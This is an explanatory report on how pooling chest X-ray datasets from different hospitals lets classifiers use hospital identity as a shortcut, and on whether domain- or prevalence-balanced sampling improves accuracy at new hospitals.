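# Balanced sampling across hospital datasets and the generalisation of chest X-ray classifiers

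## Chest X-ray classifiers, their datasets and what changes between hospitals

A chest X-ray classifier is a program that estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows each finding on a fixed list. The findings include pneumonia (an infection of the lung), effusion (fluid between the lung and the chest wall), cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pneumothorax (air in the chest cavity that lets the lung collapse). Researchers train these classifiers on public collections of hospital images, often merging collections from several hospitals into one training set. The resulting classifiers tend to do worse at hospitals that supplied none of the training images. Balanced sampling is a family of simple remedies that change how often images from each hospital, or images with and without the disease, appear during training, without changing the classifier's design.

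### From image to probability

Most work in this field follows a design that *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) applied to chest X-rays. A frontal X-ray at 224 by 224 pixels passes through a DenseNet-121, a 121-layer neural network in which layers also receive the outputs of earlier layers directly. The last layer produces fourteen numbers, one per finding, and a sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns each number z into a probability. The probabilities need not add up to one, since a patient can have an effusion and an enlarged heart at once.

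Training adjusts the network to make a loss small. Write y_c for the label of finding c (1 if present, 0 if absent) and p_c for the predicted probability. The loss for one image is then

L = − Σ_c [ y_c log p_c + (1 − y_c) log(1 − p_c) ]

If the pneumonia label is 1, a prediction of 0.8 adds 0.22 to the loss and a prediction of 0.1 adds 2.30. Ordinary training minimises the average of this loss over all training images, so it is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM). The classifier can use any pattern in the image that lowers the average loss, even one outside the lungs.

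The network starts with weights from earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled everyday photographs. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) tried four architectures and got the best results from DenseNet-121. DenseNets are still among the usual choices, according to *From Classification to Localization and Clinical Validation* (2026).

Most of the labels come from software that searches for findings in the reports radiologists write during routine care. The labeller that Irvin and colleagues built first looks for phrases from a list compiled by radiologists, then classifies each mention as positive, negative or uncertain, and finally combines the mentions into one label per finding. It records both findings as negative (0) from the sentence "no pleural effusion or pneumothorax", and records pneumonia as uncertain from a sentence about a pattern that an atypical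 infection could explain. Such software makes mistakes, so a "positive" image is one with a positive label, whether or not the finding is present.

### Four public datasets

Most research on this problem uses images from four collections. Each collection is a domain, meaning one source of images, here usually one hospital's public dataset.

The oldest of these datasets comes from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland, USA. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2017), in *ChestX-ray8*, first described 108,948 frontal images with labels for eight diseases. They then added labels for six more findings and expanded the collection to 112,120 images from 30,805 patients. The larger version is called ChestX-ray14, but many papers still call it ChestX-ray8. The Clinical Center is a research hospital, and *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026) cautions that its mix of cases may differ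 from that of routine hospitals.

CheXpert holds 224,316 images of 65,240 patients, both inpatients and outpatients, taken at Stanford Hospital in California between 2002 and 2017. MIMIC-CXR is the largest of the four. It holds 377,110 images, all from patients admitted to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2011 and 2016 (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019, *MIMIC-CXR-JPG, a large publicly available database of labeled chest radiographs*).

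PadChest is the only one of these datasets from outside the United States, which is one reason *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021) reserves it for testing. *PadChest* (Bustos, Salinas and colleagues, 2019) describes 160,868 images of about 67,000 patients from Hospital San Juan in Alicante, Spain, taken between 2009 and 2017. Physicians labelled 27% of the reports by hand, and a neural network trained on those labels labelled the rest.

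These collections are still in use. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026) trains on the NIH images and tests on CheXpert and another dataset, VinDr-CXR. Such comparisons require matching label lists that different teams drew up. The study merged the NIH labels "mass" and "nodule" to match CheXpert's "lung lesion", and it dropped hernia, which has no counterpart in the other two datasets.

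Even where the labels do match, their frequencies differ severalfold. Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, restricted the four datasets to frontal images, matched the labels and computed the prevalence of each finding, that is, the share of images labelled positive for it:

| Finding | CheXpert | PadChest | MIMIC-CXR | NIH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion | 40.28% | 5.99% | 23.18% | 11.94% |
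| Cardiomegaly | 12.38% | 9.15% | 17.05% | 2.51% |
| Pneumonia | 2.43% | 4.84% | 6.82% | 1.31% |

Effusion is almost seven times as common in CheXpert as in PadChest, while pneumonia is twice as common in PadChest. Knowing only that an image came from Stanford rather than Alicante therefore raises the probability of effusion and lowers that of pneumonia.

### Measuring accuracy at the training hospital and elsewhere

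An internal test uses unseen images from the training hospitals, and an external test uses images from a hospital that contributed no training data. For an internal test, researchers normally divide the data by patient, so that no one's X-rays appear in both the training and test sets. In a typical pair of results from *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (Rafferty and Rajan, 2025), a DenseNet-161 trained on PadChest had an average AUC over six labels of 0.944 on unseen PadChest images and 0.646 on CheXpert.

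The study trained seven networks on each dataset, and nearly all of them scored lower in external testing than in internal testing. The size of the drop for any one pair of hospitals is much less certain. Of two closely related networks trained on CheXpert, one scored 0.590 on PadChest and the other 0.880, which is higher than its internal score of 0.816. Each network was trained only once, so chance may explain much of the difference between the two.

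AUC (also AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen positive image scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUC of 0.5 corresponds to random ranking and 1.0 to perfect ranking. If three positive images score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4 and two negative ones score 0.5 and 0.2, the positive image scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.83.

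To measure worst-group accuracy, Compton and colleagues divide the test images from two hospitals into four groups by hospital and true label, compute the share of correct decisions in each group, and report the lowest. If the four accuracies are 0.95, 0.90, 0.88 and 0.30, the worst-group accuracy is 0.30.

The two measures can disagree completely. In an invented example, hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 images, and effusion is present in 40% of the images from A and 6% of those from B, roughly the rates in CheXpert and PadChest. Every image in a group gets the same score, and the classifier calls an image positive if its score is above 0.5.

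| Group | Images | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A, effusion | 400 | 0.9 | correct |
| Hospital A, no effusion | 600 | 0.3 | correct |
| Hospital B, effusion | 60 | 0.2 | wrong |
| Hospital B, no effusion | 940 | 0.1 | correct |

The classifier misses every effusion at hospital B, so its worst-group accuracy is zero, but its overall accuracy is 97%. Its AUC over all 2,000 images is 0.95, because the 60 missed patients make up only 13% of the positive images and still score higher than the 940 healthy patients from their own hospital. The AUC for hospital B alone is 1.0, so it doesn't reveal the failure either. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, and the classifier ranks hospital B's images correctly even though it scores them all below the threshold.

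A lower threshold at hospital B would rescue this classifier, but choosing one takes labelled images from hospital B, and a hospital that has just bought the software may have none. Rafferty and Rajan carried thresholds over unchanged for this reason. Their DenseNet-161 trained on CheXpert then flagged 93% of the positives in MIMIC-CXR and correctly cleared only 24% of the negatives. (The AUC there was a mere 0.561, so the threshold was not the only trouble.)

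A low worst-group accuracy shows that a classifier does badly on some group, but not why. When a finding is rare, a network may score few images above the threshold at any hospital, and accuracy on the positive groups is then low everywhere. In the experiments of Compton and colleagues, the median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia.

### Three kinds of change between hospitals

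Institutions differ in their scanners, imaging protocols, patients and collection periods (*From Adults to Children*, 2026), and the resulting differences in the data are usually called domain shift. The term covers several kinds of change that call for different remedies. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) classifies them by which probability changes between the training data and the test data. Three of its categories matter most for balanced sampling. Below, x is the image and y is the label.

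**Image appearance.** The same chest can produce different images. In Castro and colleagues' terms, the patient's anatomy z stays the same while p(x | z) changes. Bustos and colleagues describe an example. In a standard standing X-ray, the beam passes from back to front. For patients who cannot stand, staff often use a mobile machine and the beam passes from front to back, which enlarges the heart's shadow. A classifier that has seen few such images may report cardiomegaly in a patient whose heart is normal. Processing after the scan can also change how the image looks. Johnson and colleagues adjusted the MIMIC-CXR images so that every brightness level occurs about equally often, while Wang and colleagues rescaled the NIH images using display settings stored in the original files. These two procedures would give the same X-ray different contrast.

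**Prevalence.** In this kind of shift, p(y) changes between hospitals but the appearance of diseased and healthy chests does not. The probability of disease for a given image still changes. Suppose a faint haze at the base of the lung is five times as common in images with an effusion as in images without one. By Bayes' rule, an image with that haze has a 77% probability of effusion at CheXpert's prevalence and a 24% probability at PadChest's. A classifier trained on CheXpert alone would therefore give probabilities that are far too high on PadChest, though it could still rank the PadChest images correctly. Anyone who knows the prevalence at the new hospital can correct for this shift by reweighting the training images to match it.

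Two hospitals may label the same image differently, a change in p(y | x) known as concept shift. Pneumonia is the standard example, because the diagnosis rests partly on fever, blood tests and clinical judgement, none of which appear in the image. In *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020) examined NIH images that other teams had relabelled. For pneumonia, agreement between the old and new labels was as low as 10% on the F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses and reaches 100% when two sets of labels match. Castro and colleagues see no general remedy for concept shift other than recalibrating the labels or annotating images again.

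Real datasets mix all three. Some of the gap between 40.28% and 5.99% for effusion surely reflects how ill the patients were. But the figures count labels, which also depend on what radiologists at each hospital choose to mention and how the software interprets it. The prevalences alone can't separate differences in illness from differences in labelling.

### Shortcuts

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In this report, a shortcut is the feature behind such a rule, which predicts the label in the training data but not reliably elsewhere. Chest drains are a well-known example. Doctors insert a drain to treat a pneumothorax, so a classifier can find many pneumothoraces by detecting drains, but it will then tend to miss patients who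 have not yet been treated. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) uses manual drain annotations for 3,709 pneumothorax images from the NIH collection.

Pooled training, which merges several domains into one training set, can make the hospital itself a shortcut. In a pool of CheXpert and PadChest, anything that identifies the hospital, such as the style of the letters that mark left and right, also predicts effusion, because effusion rates differ between the two datasets. These cues don't help a doctor determine which patients within either hospital have an effusion.

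Neural networks train on one small batch of images per step. Random batching, the usual practice, draws each batch from the pooled set without regard to domain. Domain-balanced sampling instead draws equal numbers of images from every domain at each step, whatever their labels. Prevalence-balanced sampling selects or weights images so that the disease is equally common in every domain.

An evaluation of either method should measure both accuracy at a new hospital and the classifier's reliance on the shortcut, because one can improve without the other. More varied batches might help a network recognise effusions at a new hospital while it still uses the marker style wherever that helps. Discarding images to equalise prevalence might weaken the shortcut but lower accuracy, because fewer images remain to learn from. *Multi-Domain Balanced Sampling Improves Out-of-Distribution Generalization*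 (Tetteh, Viviano and colleagues, 2021) reported a higher average AUC from domain-balanced sampling on datasets left out of training. This is evidence about accuracy at a new hospital, but an average AUC cannot show whether the networks also stopped using the hospital as a clue.

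## How much a chest X-ray reveals about the hospital it came from

A network can use hospital identity as a shortcut only if it can identify the hospital from the image. Networks do this easily with chest X-rays, and far more accurately than they detect disease.

### Naming the hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, collected 158,323 frontal images from three American sources: the NIH Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a neural network to identify the source of each image and tested it on images not used in training. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images (99.95%) and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images (99.98%). For Indiana, which supplied fewer than 3,000 training images, it was right for 737 of 771 (95.59%).

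The network's last convolutional layer divides the image into a grid of 49 squares, and computing a separate prediction from each square helps locate the clues to the hospital. In a sample of 100 NIH images, an average of 35.7 squares per image were each enough to identify NIH with a probability of at least 95%. The count ranged from 21 to all 49, and the corners contributed most. This doesn't quite prove that most parts of an X-ray identify the hospital, because each square also draws on pixels well outside its own borders, so a marker in the corner could influence squares some distance away.

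Compton and colleagues avoided this problem by cropping each image to a central square before training. They enlarged the square to the network's usual input size and trained a DenseNet-121 to predict which of the four public datasets the image came from. Each dataset supplied the same number of images, so random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.25.

| Side of the central square (pixels) | 224 (whole image) | 128 | 64 | 32 | 16 | 8 |
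|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.999 | 0.994 | 0.974 | 0.904 | 0.796 | 0.730 |

Rafferty and Rajan also report near-perfect accuracy on whole images from these datasets. The result for the small crops is more surprising, because a square of 8 by 8 pixels covers about 0.1% of a 224 by 224 image and is far too small to show an organ. The square comes from the centre, so it also misses the markers and text near the edges.

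### Markers, scanners and file processing

Some clues are visible to anyone. Radiology technicians place a small metal token at the edge of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side, and different hospitals use different tokens. Zech and colleagues found that these tokens influenced the network's predictions particularly strongly.

Text is another visible clue. At the Boston hospital behind MIMIC-CXR, the scanner can write the orientation, the patient's position and the time directly into the pixels before the image reaches the hospital's archive, so nobody can recover the original underneath. Before releasing the dataset, Johnson and colleagues ran software that covered dates and patient identifiers with black rectangles but kept medically useful text such as the orientation. Reviewers who checked 6,900 images by hand queried some text that named a location inside the hospital,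 such as "MICU" (medical intensive care unit). The black rectangles could also help a network recognise the dataset.

Scanners can differ within one hospital too. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether Mount Sinai's portable X-rays came from inpatient wards or the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The researchers found the explanation only when they looked through the images. The wards used Konica Minolta machines and the emergency department used Fujifilm. The hospital's archive stored the Fujifilm images in inverted greyscale, with air white instead of black, and they carried distinctive text about the side and the portable scanner. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards (41.1% of images, against 32.8% in the emergency department), so even a dataset from a single hospital can link scanner and disease.

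Inverted greyscale is easy to correct. Johnson and colleagues used a field in each original file that records the direction of the greyscale, and flipped the images that needed it. Other differences are harder to undo. Hospitals store X-rays in DICOM, a medical format with more brightness levels than ordinary picture files, and research teams choose different image sizes, contrast adjustments and compression settings when they convert them. Zech and colleagues suspected that compression and processing helped to identify the hospital, but did not test this.

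Dack and Dai (2025), in *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, tried to remove such differences first. They took 100,000 frontal images from each of the four public datasets, saved them as JPEG files with the same compression setting and resized them to the same dimensions. The PadChest files had been smaller than the rest, and their spread of brightness was visibly different until they were resized. Dack and Dai also rescaled the brightness of each image to a common average and spread. They then tested whether a ResNet-50, another widely used image network, could identify an image's dataset from various altered versions of the image. Guessing would give an F1 score of about 25%.

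| What the network received | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Rectangle around the lungs, top corners blacked out | 99.28% |
| The same rectangle, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels | 93.67% |
| The same rectangle, cut into patches and shuffled | 97.81% |
| The same rectangle, with all its pixels shuffled | 62.52% |
| Lungs, heart and aorta, with everything else removed | 98.96% |
| Outlines of the organs and other structures only | 88.62% |

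The network did not need corner markers or an intact chest. Shuffling the patches scrambles the anatomy but keeps the fine texture inside each patch, and the score barely fell. Shuffling individual pixels also destroys the texture, leaving little except the proportions of bright and dark pixels. The score then dropped sharply but was still more than twice what guessing would give.

Dack and Dai conclude from this that brightness and texture identify the dataset and that anatomical structure is "largely irrelevant". The second claim is hard to reconcile with the last row of their results, where the network reached 88.62% on outlines, which have no texture. One possible reason is that the left lung fills 16.8% of the average PadChest image but only 12.2% of the average CheXpert image, by their own measurements. This difference could reflect the patients' build, their posture or how tightly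 the technicians framed the chest. Posture can also depend on how ill the patients are. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks on COVID-19 X-Rays* reports that networks could still identify the source of an image after the researchers had cut out the lungs. It lists several possible causes, including that admitted patients lie down while others stand and that a hospital may reserve one machine for its COVID-19 ward.

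Saving every file with the same settings also can't undo earlier compression. The CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR images were already JPEG files, which discard some fine detail, while the NIH and PadChest images were PNG files, which discard none. When Compton and colleagues tested only whether a crop came from the CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR pair or from the NIH and PadChest pair, accuracy was 0.996 even at 8 by 8 pixels. The difference in file format may explain this, since JPEG compresses images in blocks of that size. But contrast processing might divide the datasets in the same way, and neither study isolated the effect of compression.

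### Networks trained only to detect disease

In all of these experiments the researchers trained a network to recognise the source. A disease classifier is not trained to do this, so Compton and colleagues also examined 90 networks that they had trained only to detect disease. These networks covered nine labels and ten training sets, which were the four public datasets individually and their six possible pairs.

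Just before its final layer, a DenseNet-121 turns each image into a list of 1,024 numbers, called an embedding. The final layer computes its prediction from these numbers alone. Compton and colleagues left the networks unchanged, computed embeddings for test images from all four hospitals, and trained a linear classifier to predict which hospital each image came from. This classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold, so it can use only information that a weighted sum of the numbers can capture.

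Differences in prevalence could have distorted the test, because when one hospital has more disease, an embedding that reflects disease also helps identify the hospital. The researchers therefore trained separate linear classifiers for images with and without the disease, using equal numbers from each hospital. They also ran the procedure on images from a single hospital, where there was no difference between hospitals to detect, and accuracy was about 50%, as expected by chance.

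The linear classifiers separated images by hospital almost perfectly for every network, even when the hospitals had supplied none of the network's training images. For example, embeddings from a network trained on CheXpert to detect pneumonia could be used to distinguish NIH images from PadChest images. The lowest score, for networks trained to detect atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung), was 93%.

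Linear classifiers trained on the same embeddings to detect the disease reached only 70–80%, even though the networks had been trained to detect it. Some of that gap probably comes from errors in the disease labels, since the hospital labels are always correct.

Compton and colleagues inspected the weights in a sample of the linear classifiers and found no small group that stood out. Information about the hospital was spread across the whole embedding, which makes it harder to remove than if it were confined to a few numbers that could be deleted.

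### Medical foundation models

Developers now often start from a medical foundation model, a network already trained on a large image collection. They leave it unchanged and fit a small classifier to its embeddings. *Medical foundation models converge less under label supervision* (Tayebi Arasteh, Ziegelmayer and colleagues, 2026) compares 18 public models to test whether they represent the same images in similar ways. Some were built for chest X-rays and others for tissue slides, retinal images or everyday photographs.

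One study used each model to find the ten images most similar to each of 2,500 chest X-rays from six datasets, then counted how many of the ten any two models had in common. The average overlap across the 153 pairs of models was 9.1%. A network with random weights shared 3.6% with the public models, and chance would give 0.4%.

The overlap was much higher for some X-rays than for others. To see why, the researchers tried to predict each X-ray's average overlap from four kinds of information about it. The table gives the share of the variation that each kind explains alone and the share it adds when the other three are known.

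| Information about the X-ray | Explained alone | Added to the other three |
|---|---|---|
| Source dataset | 48.3% | 13.8% |
| View (direction of the beam) | 35.9% | 1.7% |
| Sex and age | 15.4% | 1.4% |
| The 14 findings | 10.4% | 0.7% |

The figures in the last column are smaller because the four kinds of information overlap; for example, datasets differ in their mix of views. Even so, the source dataset adds about twenty times as much as all 14 findings together.

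This shows that the models agree more about X-rays from some datasets than from others, which is weaker evidence about hospital identity than grouping X-rays by hospital would be. A few unusual images may also inflate the figure for the source dataset. The average overlap was 33.4% for the 38 of 2,500 X-rays that came from a Vietnamese collection of children's images, compared with 7.1% for MIMIC-CXR.

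A second, more direct experiment by Tayebi Arasteh and colleagues used 20,000 X-rays from ReXGradient-160K, a collection from 79 sites in three US health systems that records the maker of each scanner. Linear classifiers trained on the models' embeddings identified which of 15 makers built the scanner for 85.7% of test images. Always guessing the most common maker would have been right for 31.9%. The classifiers also identified which of 37 institutions an image came from for 46.6% of images, compared with 20.3% for always guessing the most common institution.

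The scanner's make is easy to identify from these embeddings, but the institution is much harder to identify than the near-perfect results on the four public datasets would suggest. The comparison is loose, because choosing among 37 institutions is harder than choosing among four datasets. Still, a different research team prepared each of the four datasets, whereas a single company provided ReXGradient-160K. Some of the differences that seem to identify hospitals in the public datasets may therefore come from how each team converted the files. This distinction doesn't matter for pooled training, because a classifier can use traces of file conversion as a shortcut just as well as traces of the scanner.

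### Readable information and used information

None of these experiments shows that a classifier uses information about the hospital when it makes a diagnosis. Suppose an embedding had two numbers, one that rises with the amount of fluid in the chest and one that measures the contrast of the image. If two hospitals process contrast differently, a linear classifier can identify the hospital from the second number. But the network's final layer might compute its effusion score from the first number alone, in which case the contrast difference that identifies the hospital would have no effect on the diagnosis.

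Any network that responds to texture and contrast will probably carry some information about where an image came from, whether or not that information helps with its task. Compton and colleagues examined some networks that had trained on only one hospital's images. Recognising the hospital could not have lowered their training loss, because every training image came from the same place, yet their embeddings separated all four hospitals. Training may not be necessary either. Compton and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Badgeley and colleagues in which the embeddings of a network with random weights already tended to cluster by scanner type.

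The experiments show that almost any network can pick up the hospital signal in an X-ray. Testing whether a particular classifier uses it requires changing the signal, or its link with the disease, and checking whether the predictions change.

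## How pooling datasets turns hospital identity into a shortcut

When pooled datasets come from hospitals with different rates of disease, knowing which hospital an image came from helps to predict its label. Bayes' rule gives the size of this effect.

### The log-odds of disease

Let x be an image, y its label (1 with the disease, 0 without), d the hospital, and π_d the prevalence among the training images from hospital d. The odds of disease are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. By Bayes' rule, their logarithm is a sum:

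log-odds of disease given x and d = log [ p(x | 1, d) / p(x | 0, d) ] + log [ π_d / (1 − π_d) ]

The evidence term, which contains x, measures how much more often an image like x occurs among the hospital's diseased patients than among its healthy ones. The prevalence term, which contains π_d, is the same for every patient at that hospital.

A network receives only the image x, but a chest X-ray identifies its hospital almost perfectly, so x already contains d and the formula gives the probability of disease given the image alone. The average training loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities equal the true ones. ERM therefore pushes the network to estimate both terms of the formula, and it can estimate the prevalence term only by recognising the hospital.

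In the data of Zech and colleagues, 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images had a positive pneumonia label. The prevalence terms, which are the log odds of a positive label, are therefore −0.65 and −4.41, so the same evidence from the lungs gives 43 times higher odds of pneumonia at Mount Sinai. If a lung shadow is ten times as common with pneumonia as without it, an image with that shadow has an 84% probability of pneumonia at Mount Sinai and 11% at NIH.

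A network can lower its loss by identifying the hospital, even if it detects nothing in the lungs. In an equal mix of Mount Sinai and NIH images, 17.7% are positive, and predicting that rate for every image gives an average loss of 0.467. Predicting each hospital's own rate, 34.2% for Mount Sinai and 1.2% for NIH, lowers the loss to 0.354, a reduction of about a quarter.

The 84% and 11% figures are both correct at the training hospitals, and a test on new images from those hospitals will confirm them. But the network has learned no prevalence for a third hospital, so its predictions there depend on which training hospital each image happens to resemble.

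If every image from the new hospital looks like an NIH image, every score shifts by about the same amount, which may make the probabilities inaccurate but hardly affects the AUC. If some images look more like Mount Sinai's, perhaps because they come from a portable machine, the shift differs between patients and the ranking gets worse too. For example, a patient who has the suspicious shadow and whose image looks like NIH's gets log-odds of 2.30 − 4.41 = −2.11. A patient whose lungs give no evidence either way, but whose image looks like Mount Sinai's, gets −0.65 and ranks higher.

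The evidence term also contains d, so using hospital information is not always a shortcut. If two hospitals process contrast differently, the same shade of grey might indicate fluid in one hospital's images and normal tissue in the other's. A network that adjusts for this difference identifies fluid more accurately.

*Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested the effect of the prevalence term by reversing the link between hospital and disease between training and testing. In the training set, 90% of the pneumonia images came from MIMIC-CXR and 90% of the healthy images came from CheXpert. Half of all the images were positive. The test set kept the 90% proportions but swapped the two datasets.

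A network trained by ERM classified 89% of unseen images correctly when hospital and diagnosis were linked as in training, and 37% when the link was reversed. Guessing would give 50%, and a rule that used only the hospital would have scored 90% and 10%. The network evidently relied heavily on the hospital but also used some information from the lungs. The images had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, which removes much of the detail that reveals pneumonia, so the reliance may be weaker at the usual size.

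### Pneumonia at Mount Sinai and NIH

Zech and colleagues studied the same problem at the hospitals' natural prevalences. They give two reasons for the gap in pneumonia prevalence between 34.2% and 1.2%. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department. The labelling software for Mount Sinai was also more liberal, counting an image as positive when the radiologist mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility. Part of Mount Sinai's higher recorded prevalence therefore comes from labelling, but a model can use it to lower its training loss just as it could use a real difference in illness.

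Scoring each test image by the pneumonia prevalence in its hospital's training data, without using the image itself, gave an AUC of 0.861.

The figure follows almost entirely from where the images came from. Let a be the share of positive images from the high-prevalence hospital and b the share of negative images from the low-prevalence one. The hospital-only score ranks a positive from Mount Sinai above a negative from NIH, reverses the order for a positive from NIH and a negative from Mount Sinai, and ties whenever both images come from one hospital. Counting ties as half, the AUC is

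ab + ½ [ a(1 − b) + (1 − a)b ] = (a + b)/2

Mount Sinai supplied 91% of the positives in the full datasets and NIH 80% of the negatives, which gives 0.86.

The researchers then trained DenseNet-121 networks on NIH images, on Mount Sinai images and on both, and tested each network on four sets of images. Indiana supplied no training images for pneumonia.

| Training images | Both hospitals pooled | Mount Sinai | NIH | Indiana |
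|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.773 | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.862 | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.815 |

The jointly trained network reached an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone. The single-hospital networks scored about the same on their own hospitals' images (0.802 and 0.750), so joint training barely changed how well the network separated sick from healthy patients at either hospital.

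The gain came from comparisons between images from different hospitals. In the pooled test, about three quarters of the pairs of one positive and one negative image include an image from each hospital, and the positive is nearly always from Mount Sinai. For the overall AUC to reach 0.931, the network must have scored the positive image higher in about 98% of these mixed pairs.

Learned prevalences may not explain all of that. By the same calculation, the network trained on Mount Sinai alone ranked about 89% of the mixed pairs correctly, though it had never seen an NIH image and could not have learned that pneumonia is rare there. Mount Sinai's patients may have looked sicker than NIH's. The network may also have learned scanner differences within Mount Sinai, where pneumonia was more common on the wards than in the emergency department.

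At Indiana the jointly trained network had an AUC of 0.815, significantly below its 0.931 on the pooled test (P = 0.001). But 0.815 is slightly higher than its AUC within either training hospital, so most of the drop seems to come from losing an advantage it had only on the pooled test.

The joint network also did better at Indiana than either single-hospital network. Indiana had only 39 positive images, so the joint network's 95% confidence interval runs from 0.745 to 0.885 and overlaps widely with the other two networks' intervals. Still, pooling may well have improved the network's accuracy at the new hospital, even though its internal score depended heavily on the source of the images.

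A doctor would notice the difference in the number of false alarms. For each test set, the researchers chose the threshold that caught 95% of the pneumonia images. At those thresholds, the joint network correctly cleared 70.6% of the negative images in the pooled test, a higher share than at any single hospital (45.1% at Mount Sinai, 23.4% at NIH and 23.0% at Indiana).

### Changing only the prevalence

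Natural datasets differ in too many ways to show that prevalence caused the inflated pooled score. Zech and colleagues therefore constructed five training cohorts that differed only in how they divided the pneumonia cases between the hospitals. Each cohort had 20,000 patients, 10,000 from Mount Sinai and 10,000 from NIH, and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. They also kept prevalence equal between men and women, so that sex could not serve as a clue.

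The table adds the hospital-only AUC for each cohort, calculated with the formula above. The brackets hold 95% confidence intervals.

| Prevalence at Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital-only AUC | Internal AUC, both hospitals | External AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 (0.885–0.914) | 0.641 (0.552–0.730) |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 (0.839–0.882) | 0.650 (0.548–0.752) |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 (0.707–0.772) | 0.732 (0.645–0.819) |
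| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 (0.778–0.836) | 0.703 (0.616–0.790) |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 (0.826–0.871) | 0.683 (0.591–0.775) |

The internal AUC rose with the imbalance in both directions, even when NIH had nearly all the pneumonia cases, so sicker-looking patients at Mount Sinai cannot be the whole explanation. A developer who had only the internal test would have picked the 9.9% / 0.1% network, which had the lowest AUC of the five at Indiana.

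The results of Zech and colleagues establish that imbalance inflated the internal score, but only suggest that it harmed accuracy at Indiana, the external site. External AUC fell from 0.732 with equal prevalence to 0.641 at the most extreme imbalance, but the five confidence intervals are each nearly 0.2 wide and all overlap. The reported significance tests compare each network's internal AUC with its own external AUC. All four imbalanced networks did significantly worse at Indiana than internally, while the balanced one did not (P = 0.88).

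The network trained on the full pool, with its natural and very unequal prevalences, scored 0.815 at Indiana, compared with 0.732 for the network trained on the balanced cohort. The full datasets held nearly 16,000 positive images, while each cohort held only about 1,000. Indiana had just 39 positives, so the difference may be noise, but it is what one would expect if additional cases can help more than a shortcut hurts.

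### Adding a second hospital

Compton and colleagues examined this trade-off on a much larger scale, using the four public datasets. They trained a DenseNet-121 on one hospital's images to predict one label, then trained another on those images plus a second hospital's. They tested both networks on the same images, drawn from both hospitals, and compared worst-group accuracy. This gave 108 settings, from four starting hospitals, three possible additions to each and nine labels. They trained every network three times with different random seeds.

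This design favours the larger training set because it includes images from both hospitals, while the single-hospital network is tested on a hospital it has never seen. Worst-group accuracy still fell in 47 of the 108 settings (43%). When the researchers cut the combined training set to the size of the original, accuracy fell in 51% of settings, so the extra images had partly offset the loss in accuracy.

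Adding data from other sources can also lower accuracy outside radiology. *The Data Addition Dilemma* (Shen, Raji and Chen, 2024) found that in intensive-care records it sometimes reduced overall accuracy and accuracy for the worst-off subgroup. The paper points to a trade-off between the benefit of more data and the harm from a training mix that no longer resembles the test data. That harm can't easily explain the losses in the X-ray study, where adding the second hospital brought the training mix closer to the test mix.

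Compton and colleagues attribute the losses to the link between hospital and disease. To check this, they split the test images into two groups, according to whether a rule based only on the hospital would label them correctly. Effusion, for example, is far more common in CheXpert than in PadChest, so the rule predicts effusion for every CheXpert image and for no PadChest image. The shortcut group contains the images this rule gets right, which are CheXpert images with effusion and PadChest images without it. The leftover group contains the remaining images, which the rule gets wrong.

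If a network starts to use hospital identity as a cue, its accuracy should rise on the shortcut group and fall on the leftover group. Getting better at reading lungs should not lower its accuracy on either group. In 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell, accuracy rose on the shortcut group and fell on the leftover group.

This is good evidence, though a little weaker than it appears from the 79%. The researchers looked at settings where the worst group had deteriorated, and in 44 of the 47 the two-hospital network's worst group belonged to the leftover images, so some fall in accuracy on those images was likely from the start. The accompanying rise in accuracy on the shortcut group is more informative. Equalising prevalence between the hospitals also raised worst-group accuracy in nearly all of the 47 settings, which fits the same explanation.

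The shortcut may also be present in the other 61 settings. In 92 of the 108 settings, the worst group was part of the leftover group. If the first hospital has few diseased patients, a second hospital can supply enough examples for the network to learn what the disease looks like, and this gain can exceed the loss from the shortcut.

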